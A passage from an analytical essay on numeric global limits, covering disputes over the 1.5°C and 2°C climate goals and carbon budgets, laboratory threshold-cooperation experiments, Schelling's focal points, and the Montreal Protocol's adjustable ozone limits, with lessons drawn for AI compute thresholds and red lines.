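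The agreement does not specify how long the world must stay above 1.5°C before the goal counts as broken. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the baseline, but natural swings such as El Niño can make a single year warmer or cooler. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, stresses that one hot year is not overshoot. The IPCC uses 20-year averages. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so an average of the past 20 years is about a quarter of a degree below the current temperature. Someone who waited for that average to pass 1.5°C would learn of the breach about ten years late.

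These choices make the remaining budget very uncertain, especially now that little of it is left. In 2025 Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators every year, estimated that the world could emit another 130 Gt of CO₂ from January 2025 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. A few months later the Global Carbon Project estimated 170 Gt from January 2026. The world emitted roughly 40 Gt during 2025, so Forster's estimate would have left about 90 Gt by then. Two careful groups thus differed by a factor of almost two. A government that based its 2030 pledge on the remaining budget would get very different answers depending on whose estimate it used.

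The bigger misunderstanding is that 2°C marks the edge of safety. Reto Knutti, Joeri Rogelj and two co-authors examined this belief in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016). They found that no scientific assessment had clearly defended 2°C as a safe level of warming, and argued that science alone could not do so, since what counts as safe depends on how much harm people will accept and who suffers it. Some parts of the climate system may have real cliffs. A 2022 review led by David Armstrong McKay put the most likely threshold for the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet at 1.5°C, but with a range from 0.8°C to 3°C. No cliff is known to lie at exactly 1.5°C or 2°C. (Whether a danger line that nobody can locate still makes people cooperate is a question that experimenters have tested in the laboratory.)

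Some people who know the field well still talk as if there were a threshold at 2°C. Raftery's article twice calls 2°C a "tipping point". UNEP now takes care to write that passing 1.5°C "does not mark a single uniform state of risk" and that every further fraction of a degree adds danger. The goal's record on precision is mixed because most specialists have understood it as a convention, but not everyone else has.

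Knutti and colleagues nevertheless thought that global temperature was the best quantity for a climate target. They considered 2°C useful for anchoring discussion but ineffective at triggering the necessary emissions cuts. They wanted governments to spend less effort on where mitigation should end and more on how to start it, because 1.5°C and 2°C required very similar decisions at the time.

### Balancing the budget with future carbon removal

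A carbon budget can allow extra emissions if someone promises to remove the same amount of carbon from the air later. Suppose 500 Gt remain in the budget and the world emits 800 Gt. Removing 300 Gt before 2100 would bring net emissions back to 500 Gt.

The computer models that produce climate pathways came to rely heavily on removing CO₂ from the air. Their main method was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants that absorb CO₂, burning them to make electricity, and burying the CO₂ from the chimney. Of the 116 pathways in the IPCC's 2014 assessment that were likely to stay below 2°C, 101 used large-scale carbon removal in the second half of the century, although hardly anyone had built a bioenergy power station that captured and stored its CO₂.

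The models favoured removal partly because they minimise total cost and give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, which is typical of these models, removing a tonne of CO₂ for $200 in 60 years' time counts as a cost of about $11 today. A model will therefore select that removal over cutting a tonne of emissions now for $50, without accounting for the possibility that people in the 2080s might be unable or unwilling to pay.

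Oliver Geden, a German policy analyst, argued in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (*Nature*, 2015) that politics also played a part, because policymakers were pressing their scientific advisers for good news. In his view, as emissions kept rising, the advisers should at some point have reported that 2°C was out of reach. Instead they assumed more carbon removal, which let them keep telling politicians that there was just enough time if they acted now. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, two climate scientists, objected to this practice on moral grounds in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). They called it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" because, if removal fails, the people who suffer most will be the poor and the young, who did not choose to take the risk.

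Modellers reply that governments asked what meeting the goal would take, so their pathways set out the conditions, including some that may be impossible. They say they never predicted carbon removal on this scale, but that the world will need some removal in any case, because farming, aviation and cement will keep producing emissions that are very hard to eliminate.

They have also changed the models. The IPCC's 2018 report included a 1.5°C pathway with very low energy demand and no bioenergy with carbon capture. *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement temperature goal* (Rogelj et al., 2019) proposed that modellers set a limit on peak warming. This would rule out pathways that exceed the target temperature for decades and then remove enough carbon dioxide to return to it by 2100. The scenarios behind UNEP's 2026 report stay within limits on what modellers consider feasible and sustainable,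 as Rogelj (2026) pointed out.

The modellers are probably right about their own intentions. But politicians could treat a modelled pathway as proof that the goal was still achievable, and so put off the cuts needed to keep it achievable. The goal was gamed even though nobody cheated. Modellers answered the question governments had asked, governments avoided admitting failure, and campaigners kept a goal to rally people around.

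The practice continues, but more openly. UNEP's lowest remaining 1.5°C pathway requires removing roughly 320 Gt of CO₂ over this century, about eight years' worth of current emissions. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this. People now remove about 2 Gt a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Removing all 320 Gt between 2050 and 2100 would require removing 6.4 Gt a year.

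UNEP also changed the benchmark in 2026. Its old 1.5°C scenario assumed that deep cuts had started in 2020, which they had not, so UNEP switched to one that starts in 2025 and allows more overshoot. The 2035 gap between the most ambitious pledges and the 1.5°C pathway is 16 Gt under the new scenario and would have been 25 Gt under the old one. UNEP explained the change and had a good reason for it, since nobody can follow a pathway that starts in the past, but the change reduced the gap by more than a third without any new pledges. Nardo's AI schedule has the opposite problem, since it kept its base year and left the whole industry over the limit.

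Countries can game their pledges more simply, by promising what they expect to happen anyway. Rogelj noted that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set emissions targets much higher than the emissions they would reach on current trends. UNEP can therefore learn almost nothing about these countries' effort from their compliance.

### The budget as a permit

Low-lying countries such as Tuvalu could lose much of their land to rising seas at 2°C of warming, so small island states saw an agreement on that goal as the world's consent to their loss. They took the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" to the Copenhagen summit in 2009. Climate Analytics (2025) cites the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C would expose about 10 million fewer people to sea-level rise than 2°C. Even the lower limit comes too late for some places. Health Policy Watch quotes a warning from UNEP's September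 2026 report on overshoot that on small islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

The islands partly won the argument. Between 2013 and 2015, experts and negotiators reviewed the 2°C goal for the UN. They advised governments to treat 2°C as a "defence line", with less warming always preferable, and rejected the idea that warming is safe up to that point. A few months later, the Paris Agreement set the goal at "well below" 2°C and added the 1.5°C aspiration. The parties took five years from Cancún to tighten the number this one time, whereas the ozone treaty has a built-in procedure for adjusting its schedules.

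The phrase "remaining carbon budget" also implies that the remaining emissions are available to use, just as a household with £500 left in its budget feels free to spend it. India and other developing countries argue that rich countries have already used far more than their share, and that what remains should go to people who still lack reliable electricity. This is a strong argument about fairness, and it also treats the remaining emissions as something somebody is entitled to.

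Fossil fuel producers can make a much weaker version of the same claim. Each can say that its new oil field fits within the budget if others don't develop theirs. The 2025 *Production Gap Report*, by the Stockholm Environment Institute and two partners, found that governments together plan to produce more than twice as much fossil fuel in 2030 as a 1.5°C pathway allows.

Campaigners have also used the carbon budget to argue against the fossil fuel industry. In 2011 the think tank Carbon Tracker compared the budget with the world's reserves of coal, oil and gas, and concluded that companies could not burn most of their reserves if the world was to stay within 2°C. The idea of "unburnable carbon", as it called the excess, became a main argument of the movement to sell fossil fuel shares. A budget can thus license people to use what remains, but it can also restrain them by showing that they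 want to use more than that.

There is little evidence that any country raised its emissions because the goal allowed it. Countries whose emissions grew had reasons to burn more fuel anyway. The goal also sets no limit for individual countries, so none can point to unused room under its own limit, as parties A, B and C could in the earlier example. A collective goal seems less prone to the permission effect than a limit on each party, but if the world exceeds it, no particular country has broken it.

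### The dispute over replacing the goal

The best-known attack on the 2 °C goal is *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, a comment published in *Nature* in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. In it, the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former NASA associate administrator, argued that the goal had failed both scientifically and politically. They considered it effectively unachievable because the models that still met it depended on very optimistic assumptions about technology and cooperation. They also thought it let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action", as edie reported.

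They also thought temperature was the wrong thing to measure. Average surface temperature had risen slowly since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat, so someone who watched only the surface might think the problem had eased. Governments also cannot guarantee a particular temperature. Kennel said in a university release, *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), that diplomats who negotiate over temperature "do not know what they are signing up to".

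Victor and Kennel wanted governments to track "vital signs", including the concentration of greenhouse gases, the heat stored in the oceans and temperatures in the far north. Governments could use these measures to set goals for things they control more directly.

Climate scientists answered within days. In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the physicist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) argued that the slow warming since 1998 was a short-term fluctuation that did not matter for a limit meant to last a century. He defended surface temperature as the measure because most of the damage, from heatwaves to rising seas, depends on it, whereas deep-ocean heat content has little direct connection with anything people experience. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* disputed the claim that nobody could convert 2°C into emission limits for countries and regions. The energy researcher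 Koomey also defended the limit in *The Case for the 2 C Warming Limit*, but found Victor's long answer to his critics clearer than the condensed article in *Nature*.

Rahmstorf had the stronger argument about measurement. The years after 2014 were much hotter, and the apparent pause in warming disappeared. A list of vital signs would also have let governments choose whichever one looked best, and preventing that is the main advantage of a single number.

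The goal's defenders have a weaker case on feasibility. UNEP still has a pathway with a two-in-three chance of limiting peak warming to 1.9°C, so Victor and Kennel have not been proved right about 2°C. But that pathway requires global emissions to fall by 24 percent in ten years, and current pledges would deliver about half of that. Kennel's complaint about diplomats was also well founded. Governments signed up to 1.5°C without agreeing who would make the cuts, and they still had not agreed ten years later.

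In *An actionable climate target* (2016), Geden proposed a different replacement: governments should concentrate on net zero emissions, which the Paris Agreement also mentions. A single country, city or company can reach net zero, though it can't limit warming to 1.5°C alone, and outsiders can see whether it is heading there. Many governments have in effect taken this advice, though they usually justify their net-zero dates by citing the 1.5°C goal. Net zero also has a loophole, because a country that expects to remove a lot of carbon can set a date and keep emitting.

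The argument returned to *Nature* in January 2026, with the world close to passing 1.5°C. *As we breach 1.5°C, we must replace temperature limits* (2026) called for goals that guide countries towards the most urgent task, shifting their economies to clean energy. Unlike Victor and Kennel's vital signs, the proposal keeps a single clear number. The disagreement is now less about whether to have a single number than about whether it should measure warming or progress towards clean energy.

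A clean energy target has some advantages over a temperature goal. Countries can measure clean energy every year, governments can increase it by building power stations, and success doesn't depend on what happens in 2080. At the 2023 Dubai summit, governments agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. Late in 2025, the International Energy Agency expected them to fall just short, reaching about 2.6 times the 2022 level.

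Clean energy is a proxy for a safe climate, and countries can increase it without reducing emissions. Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy, 20 of them clean, and ten years later uses 130, 45 of them clean. It could meet a target of 35 percent clean energy even though its fossil fuel use has risen from 80 units to 85. Such a target would also leave out deforestation and methane from cattle. Governments would still need a temperature goal, or something like it, to work out how much clean energy is enough.

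### The goal after 1.5°C

UN officials gradually gave up on staying below 1.5°C. In November 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said a temporary overshoot was inevitable, according to the United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025). In its September 2026 overshoot report, UNEP for the first time called staying below the limit impossible rather than unlikely, Eos noted. The October gap report confirmed that the goal could no longer be met with little or no overshoot.

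UNEP kept the 1.5°C figure. Its executive director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above", which makes 1.5°C a level to return to rather than a limit to stay below. On the best pathway still available, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Climate Analytics, which had defended the limit for years, disliked how UNEP presented this. Its *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised UNEP for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out.

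Rogelj has made the most useful case for keeping the 1.5°C goal. He accepts that the world will pass 1.5°C, and asks how far temperatures will exceed it, for how long, and how people can bring them back down. Answering these questions requires a fixed line to measure from. If governments responded to missing the goal by raising it to 1.7°C, they would erase the record of that failure.

The line also makes it possible to ask who is responsible for crossing it. In *Exceeding 1.5 °C requires rethinking accountability in climate policy*, a comment in the same issue of *Nature*, Ganti, Fuss and colleagues (2026), including Rogelj, called for a scientific basis for deciding what each country must do once warming exceeds 1.5°C. Several of them had already proposed one, the "net-zero carbon debt", which is the amount by which a country's emissions up to the date it reaches net zero exceed its fair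 share of the 1.5°C budget. Countries would have to agree on what a fair share is, which they have failed to do for thirty years. Even so, each debt belongs to a particular country, unlike a global overshoot of 0.2°C.

A serious objection to letting the world pass 1.5°C and return to it later is that no one can now say for certain that the world has failed until 2100, when nearly everyone who made the promise will be dead. Before 2026, passing 1.5°C would have counted as failure. Limits on how far and for how long temperatures may exceed 1.5°C would restore some pressure, but governments have not agreed on any.

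So far, technical advances such as cheap solar panels have made the temperature goals easier to meet without changing what a degree of warming means. Better algorithms, by contrast, keep changing what a given amount of training compute can do. The exception among climate technologies would be solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A country could use it to hold warming at 1.5°C while CO₂ kept building up and the oceans kept growing more acidic. If the spraying ever stopped, the warming it had masked would arrive within a decade or two.

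## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared disaster

Experimenters can use a threshold public-goods game to study on a small scale what they can't test in the climate talks, because nobody can rerun the talks without the 2°C goal or with a danger line that every government knows exactly. Each player holds some money and decides how much to contribute to a common effort. If the total falls short of a threshold, every player loses money, including those who contributed. Experimenters can tell some groups exactly where the threshold is and others only roughly, to test whether knowing the number makes people cooperate.

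### Why a known threshold changes the game

Suppose four neighbours on a riverbank have €20 each and can pay for flood defences. In the simplest version, every euro anyone pays prevents 33 cents of damage to each of the four. The group gets back €1.33 from that euro, but the person who paid it gets back only 33 cents. Each neighbour does best by paying nothing and letting the others pay, which economists call free riding.

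Now suppose the defences hold if the neighbours pay €12 in total, and otherwise fail and cost each of them €8. If all four pay €3, nobody gains by paying less, because they would save at most €3 and lose €8. Paying nothing is also stable, because someone who expects no help would have to pay €12 to avoid losing €8. The threshold turns the free-riding problem into a coordination problem, since all four prefer that everyone pays and each will pay if they expect the others to. An equal split of the €12 is an obvious focal point.

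Finally, suppose the neighbours know only that the total needed is between €0 and €24, with every amount equally likely. The average is still €12, but each euro now lowers the chance of a flood by 1/24, which is worth €8 ÷ 24, or 33 cents, to each neighbour. These are the same figures as in the first version, so each neighbour again does better by free riding, even though the group would do best to pay the full €24 and remove the risk. Cooperation becomes stable again only if the range is no more than €8 wide, because then each euro saves the person who pays it at least a euro.

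### How much uncertainty groups can stand

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, economists at Columbia University, tested this reasoning on students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. If the group missed the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

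Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If every player gave an equal share of 15 chips, each spent €6 and avoided the €15 loss. Eight of these groups reached the threshold. Ten other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the value after they had contributed. Nine of them gave too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, did not undermine cooperation. If this carries over to AI, governments could disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still act together, as long as they agreed on what would trigger it.

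An uncertain danger still motivates people more than no danger. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared these results with a game that had the same chips but no disaster. Groups gave 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when they knew there was one but not where it was, and 151 when they knew where it was. The uncertain threshold raised contributions by more than half, but groups still failed to avoid the disaster.

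The economists then varied the width of the range while keeping its midpoint at 150. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used 500 students, including those from the two original versions. Their theory gives an exact width at which cooperation should collapse. One more chip within the range lowers the chance of disaster by 1 ÷ *width*, so to the player who gives it, it is worth

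€15 ÷ *width* + €0.05

An expensive chip costs €1, so it pays for itself only if the width is at most 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Possible threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its giver | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
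| 145–155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply where the theory predicted. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the disaster still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, no group gave enough to have any chance.

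The average pledge rose from 14.7 chips per player when the threshold was certain to 15.8 when its possible range was widest, but the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. Ambitious pledges are therefore poor evidence that the parties will act.

The experiment also shows that a focal point can fail. Players facing the widest range knew that 200 chips would remove all risk, and 200 was the target they proposed most often. But only two of the 100 players gave the 20 chips each that it required. Each player could save money by giving less. The target of 150 worked in the other game because players were certain to lose €15 if their group reached only 149. A numeric global goal for AI would give governments an agreed number without the certainty of a loss if they missed it.

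### Later experiments

Players in the one-shot game cannot learn from what others do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round version played by 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

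Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the experimenters gave some of the uncertain groups an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average total | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
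| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. There were only ten groups in each version, so its effect on the share of groups reaching $120 was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Even after that warning, only a fifth of groups contributed the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. Better science can apparently restore cooperation late in the game, but only if it locates the danger quite precisely. Even then, groups tend to aim for the middle of the range and accept the remaining risk.

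Experimenters in Vienna did not reproduce Barrett and Dannenberg's result. They ran a similar ten-player game, but the expensive chips cost less and there were no practice rounds. Uncertainty about the threshold made no significant difference to contributions, and most players kept their pledges, unlike those in Magdeburg. The practice rounds may explain this, since they had shown the Magdeburg students that other people fall short of their pledges. Governments have also seen many promises broken, so the Magdeburg game is probably closer to their situation.

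The Vienna team also tried a version in which every player had to reach the threshold individually, so generous players could not make up for a stingy one. Groups did very well when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they did not. This version may fit AI better than climate change. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, extra caution by the others would not compensate, whereas one country's emissions cuts can offset another's increase.

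### Targets set without knowing the danger line

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) put players in a position closer to that of diplomats choosing a global goal. They divided 195 students into groups of five, and each group had a total of 100 chips. Disaster, which would cost each player €20, was certain if a group contributed 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only at 100. Each player proposed a target, and the middle proposal became the group's target. The players then made pledges and contributed in two stages, seeing one another's choices after each stage.

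In three versions of the game, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. The grades did not affect anyone's payment. Players gave them after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end, depending on the version.

- **Targets** rose. Without a review, players proposed about 79 chips on average, and with a review either after the pledges or at the end they proposed about 92.
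- **Pledges** also rose somewhat, mainly because players with a higher group target pledged more.
- **Contributions** hardly changed when the review came early or midway. When players knew it would come at the end, they gave 19 percent more than without a review, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 percent. Chance could explain that difference.

In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Players who expected a review seem to have wanted to look ambitious, and setting a high target cost them little. They also rated themselves more generously than their groupmates did, with an average of 2.4 in the final review compared with 3.6 from their groupmates (lower is better).

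Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, compared with 59 in groups that chose less. More cooperative groups may simply choose higher targets, so this doesn't prove that high targets cause high contributions. All the groups had to set a target, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without one. The number of free riders distinguished high-contributing groups from low-contributing ones much more clearly than the target did. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.7 players who contributed almost nothing at first, and others responded by cutting their own contributions. The eleven groups that gave at least 75 chips had only one such player in total.

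A group can do worse with a policymaker who guesses where the danger line is than with no policymaker. In an experiment reported in the working paper *Effects of Threshold Uncertainty on Common-Pool Resources* (Adler Mandelbaum, 2015), groups withdrew tokens from a shared pool of 1,000, which partly refilled after each round. If the pool fell below 327, it stopped refilling and the players lost a third of their tokens. In one version, a player acting as policymaker guessed where the line was and set a target, which could change each round and took effect only some of the time. The pool ran out sooner and the players earned less than when people watched the pool and acted on their own beliefs. Because the targets were both uncertain and poorly enforced, the result doesn't show which flaw did more damage. It does suggest that governments could do worse by announcing a numeric goal and then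 ignoring it than by setting no goal.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

If nobody can locate the danger, negotiators might look for a line that is easy to recognise. Schelling, whose idea of focal points provides the main argument for a number, thought that the best lines usually mark differences of kind. His book *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), gives the example of poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. Both sides could understand a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies in the middle of a war had no good way to settle.

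A limit of degree also has no natural stopping place. Schelling asked of a rule allowing some nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A complete ban makes the first use unmistakable, but when some use is allowed, each step looks much like the one before, so the other side can't easily tell whether a small breach is an accident, a test of its resolve or the end of the agreement.

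Lake Kinneret, which supplies much of Israel's fresh water, illustrates the problem. Adler Mandelbaum recounts that the government set a "red line" for the water level, below which pumping was supposed to stop. The government moved the line down when the water approached or passed it. Because the limit was a matter of degree, officials could always argue that a slightly lower lake was not very different from the current one.

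For AI, this argument favours red lines over numeric ceilings. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is not visibly different from one trained with 10²⁵, but every government would recognise the change if an AI system were given authority to launch nuclear weapons, one of the red lines campaign's examples. Zero is the only number that also marks a difference in kind, so a ban on all new frontier training would come close to "no gas", although someone would have to define "frontier", probably with a number.

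Schelling was mainly writing about tacit bargaining, though, in which enemies communicate through their actions. AI negotiators can meet, draft definitions and negotiate exact figures. He noted that the Geneva conventions on prisoners and hospitals, which lawyers had worked out in detail beforehand, held up well in the Second World War. A figure can also become conspicuous through use. Schelling pointed out that lines of latitude are arbitrary but appear on everybody's map, and the 38th parallel became a natural place to stop fighting in Korea. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could become conspicuous in the same way if draft AI treaties keep repeating it.

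Many AI red lines also hide a question of degree. A ban on AI systems building better AI systems would have to specify how much help a human researcher may get from one. Limits that ban a kind of act outright are also hard to restore once broken. Schelling expected the tradition against using nuclear weapons to be much weaker after someone broke it, while a country that exceeds a numeric limit by 2 percent can come back under it. Verbal limits therefore seem better for acts that are easy to recognise and that no government should ever permit. Numeric limits suit continuous activities that inspectors can measure, so they are more useful as triggers than for marking where catastrophe begins.

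### From students to states

A game with €15 at stake can't predict how often governments will cooperate, but it is useful for comparing conditions. The groups in Magdeburg differed mainly in what the experimenters told them, so this must largely explain why eight in ten succeeded under one condition and none under another. If uncertainty changes governments' incentives in the same way, it should weaken their cooperation too, though nobody can say by how much.

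Several features of the laboratory make cooperation easier than it would be between states. The chips measured each player's effort perfectly, so nobody could game the number, and everyone saw what the others gave. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries' climate pledges are hard to compare because they come in different units. The players also had equal resources, which states do not. In an earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three players in each group of six contribute heavily at first and left the other three richer by having them contribute nothing. The richer players went on giving less than the poorer ones, although letting everyone make pledges greatly improved the group's chances of avoiding the disaster.

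Most importantly for AI, no player in these games could profit from the disaster. A government or company that expects a dangerous model to give it a decisive lead faces a temptation that these games leave out.

Other differences could make cooperation easier for states. They deal with one another for decades, can punish cheats, and can make one agreement depend on another. Free riding generally gets worse in larger groups, and only a few countries can currently train the most advanced models. The loss could also be much greater. In the formula above, raising the loss from €15 to €95 would make cooperation stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. If governments believed that an AI catastrophe would destroy them along with everyone else, they might tolerate far more uncertainty than the students did. But they would all have to believe this at the same time, and at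 present they do not.

Uncertainty about AI is also much greater than in these experiments. In the Magdeburg games, cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be about 7 percent above or below its expected value, even though the players knew the range and the odds. The compute thresholds in AI treaty proposals, which serve different purposes, span a factor of 10,000, and nobody knows whether danger begins at any particular amount of training compute. Agreeing on one figure would set a rule but wouldn't resolve that uncertainty.

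The parties themselves would therefore need to attach a consequence to the figure. In the game with the widest range, a fine of €1 for each chip a player held back would make contributing worthwhile whatever the others did. Someone has to impose such a fine, which is difficult when the offender is a great power and punishing it would also hurt the punisher. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a treaty that solved this problem by restricting trade.

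## The ozone treaty's production limits

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that numeric limits can work in a global treaty. It limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. After the parties met in November 2026, the treaty's UN office, the Ozone Secretariat, reported that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

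The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets numeric limits for individual countries but no numeric goal for the ozone layer. Its preamble states the aim, the eventual elimination of these substances, without a number. The treaty's success is therefore stronger evidence about limits than about collective goals such as 1.5°C.

### The first figures

Twenty-four countries signed the treaty in September 1987. Developed countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993, and cut them by half from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze their production and consumption of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

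The 50 percent figure was a compromise. The United States had wanted cuts of up to 95 percent, and the European Community no more than about 20 percent. Scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they had not yet established its cause, and the negotiators left it out of their calculations. The agreed cut proved much too small. Later modelling showed that under the 1987 limits, ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising well into the twenty-first century.

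To add different gases together, the treaty assigns each one an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the amount of ozone that a kilogram of the gas destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. A country's total for a group of gases is

total = (tonnes of gas 1 × its ODP) + (tonnes of gas 2 × its ODP) + …

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, with an ODP of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8. Its ODP-weighted total is 1,400 tonnes, so a 50 percent cut leaves it 700. If its electronics factories still need CFC-113 as a solvent, it can keep making all 500 tonnes, which count as 400, and make 300 tonnes of CFC-12. Countries could start with the easiest cuts, and nobody had to negotiate a separate schedule for each gas. Halons had their own group, so no country could trade them against CFCs.

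These weights are estimates, and the parties can correct them. The 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so each tonne counted for a seventh less.

The negotiators also chose to limit something easy to count. CFCs leaked from hundreds of millions of appliances, but a small number of large chemical plants made them, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. The treaty therefore limits production and "consumption", which the original text on EUR-Lex defines as production plus imports minus exports. Because one country's exports are another's imports, officials can compare the two countries' records.

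### How the parties tighten the limits

The parties to the treaty can correct a wrong number through a procedure called adjustment. Article 2(9), reprinted in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), lets them change both the ozone-depleting potentials and the size and timing of the cuts.

1. **Experts report.** At least every four years, separate panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the affected industries, who can tell the parties which uses have workable substitutes.
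2. **A party proposes a change.** The Secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. **The parties decide.** They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. So far they have always reached consensus.
4. **The change binds everyone.** It takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. No parliament has to ratify it, and a country that dislikes it can only leave the treaty.

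Adjustments apply only to gases the treaty already covers. Adding a gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London in 1990. The adjustments, adopted on 29 June, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added several chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992.

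By the London meeting, scientists had linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs and found ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The parties agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. The table shows what share of their 1986 production developed countries could still produce in a given year under each version, excluding small exemptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries.

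| Version | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists six rounds of adjustments to the limits between 1990 and 2007. The limits remained a useful focal point despite these revisions, probably because everyone could see which way the figures were moving. Companies that had invested in substitutes even had a reason to want stricter limits, which would enlarge their market. In MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, the United States and China could each veto a tighter compute cap.

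### Room to grow in developing countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could wait ten years before starting their cuts, as long as they stayed below that level. About 3.8 billion people lived in developing countries at the time, so if all of these countries had moved up to the limit, they would have used about 1.1 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole world used in 1986. This permitted growth could have cancelled out all the rich countries' cuts.

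The Montreal Protocol also gave these countries a reason to increase their use. It based their later limits on their average consumption in 1995–1997, years that were still in the future, so a country that used more CFCs in those years would start its cuts from a higher level. (Nardo chose a past base year for the AI target to avoid this problem.) Developed countries had a past base year, 1986, but a country could add the output of certain unfinished plants to its 1986 figure if it completed them by the end of 1990. The negotiators wrote this clause for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants.

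CFC use grew in several developing countries, most importantly in China, but stayed far below the limit. China used an average of about 58,000 tonnes a year in 1995–1997, or 0.05 kilograms per person. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because millions of Chinese families were buying their first refrigerator.

Money also helped bring countries into the treaty. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined only after the London meeting set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries froze their CFC use in 1999 and had to end it by 2010. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions.

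### What the weights left out

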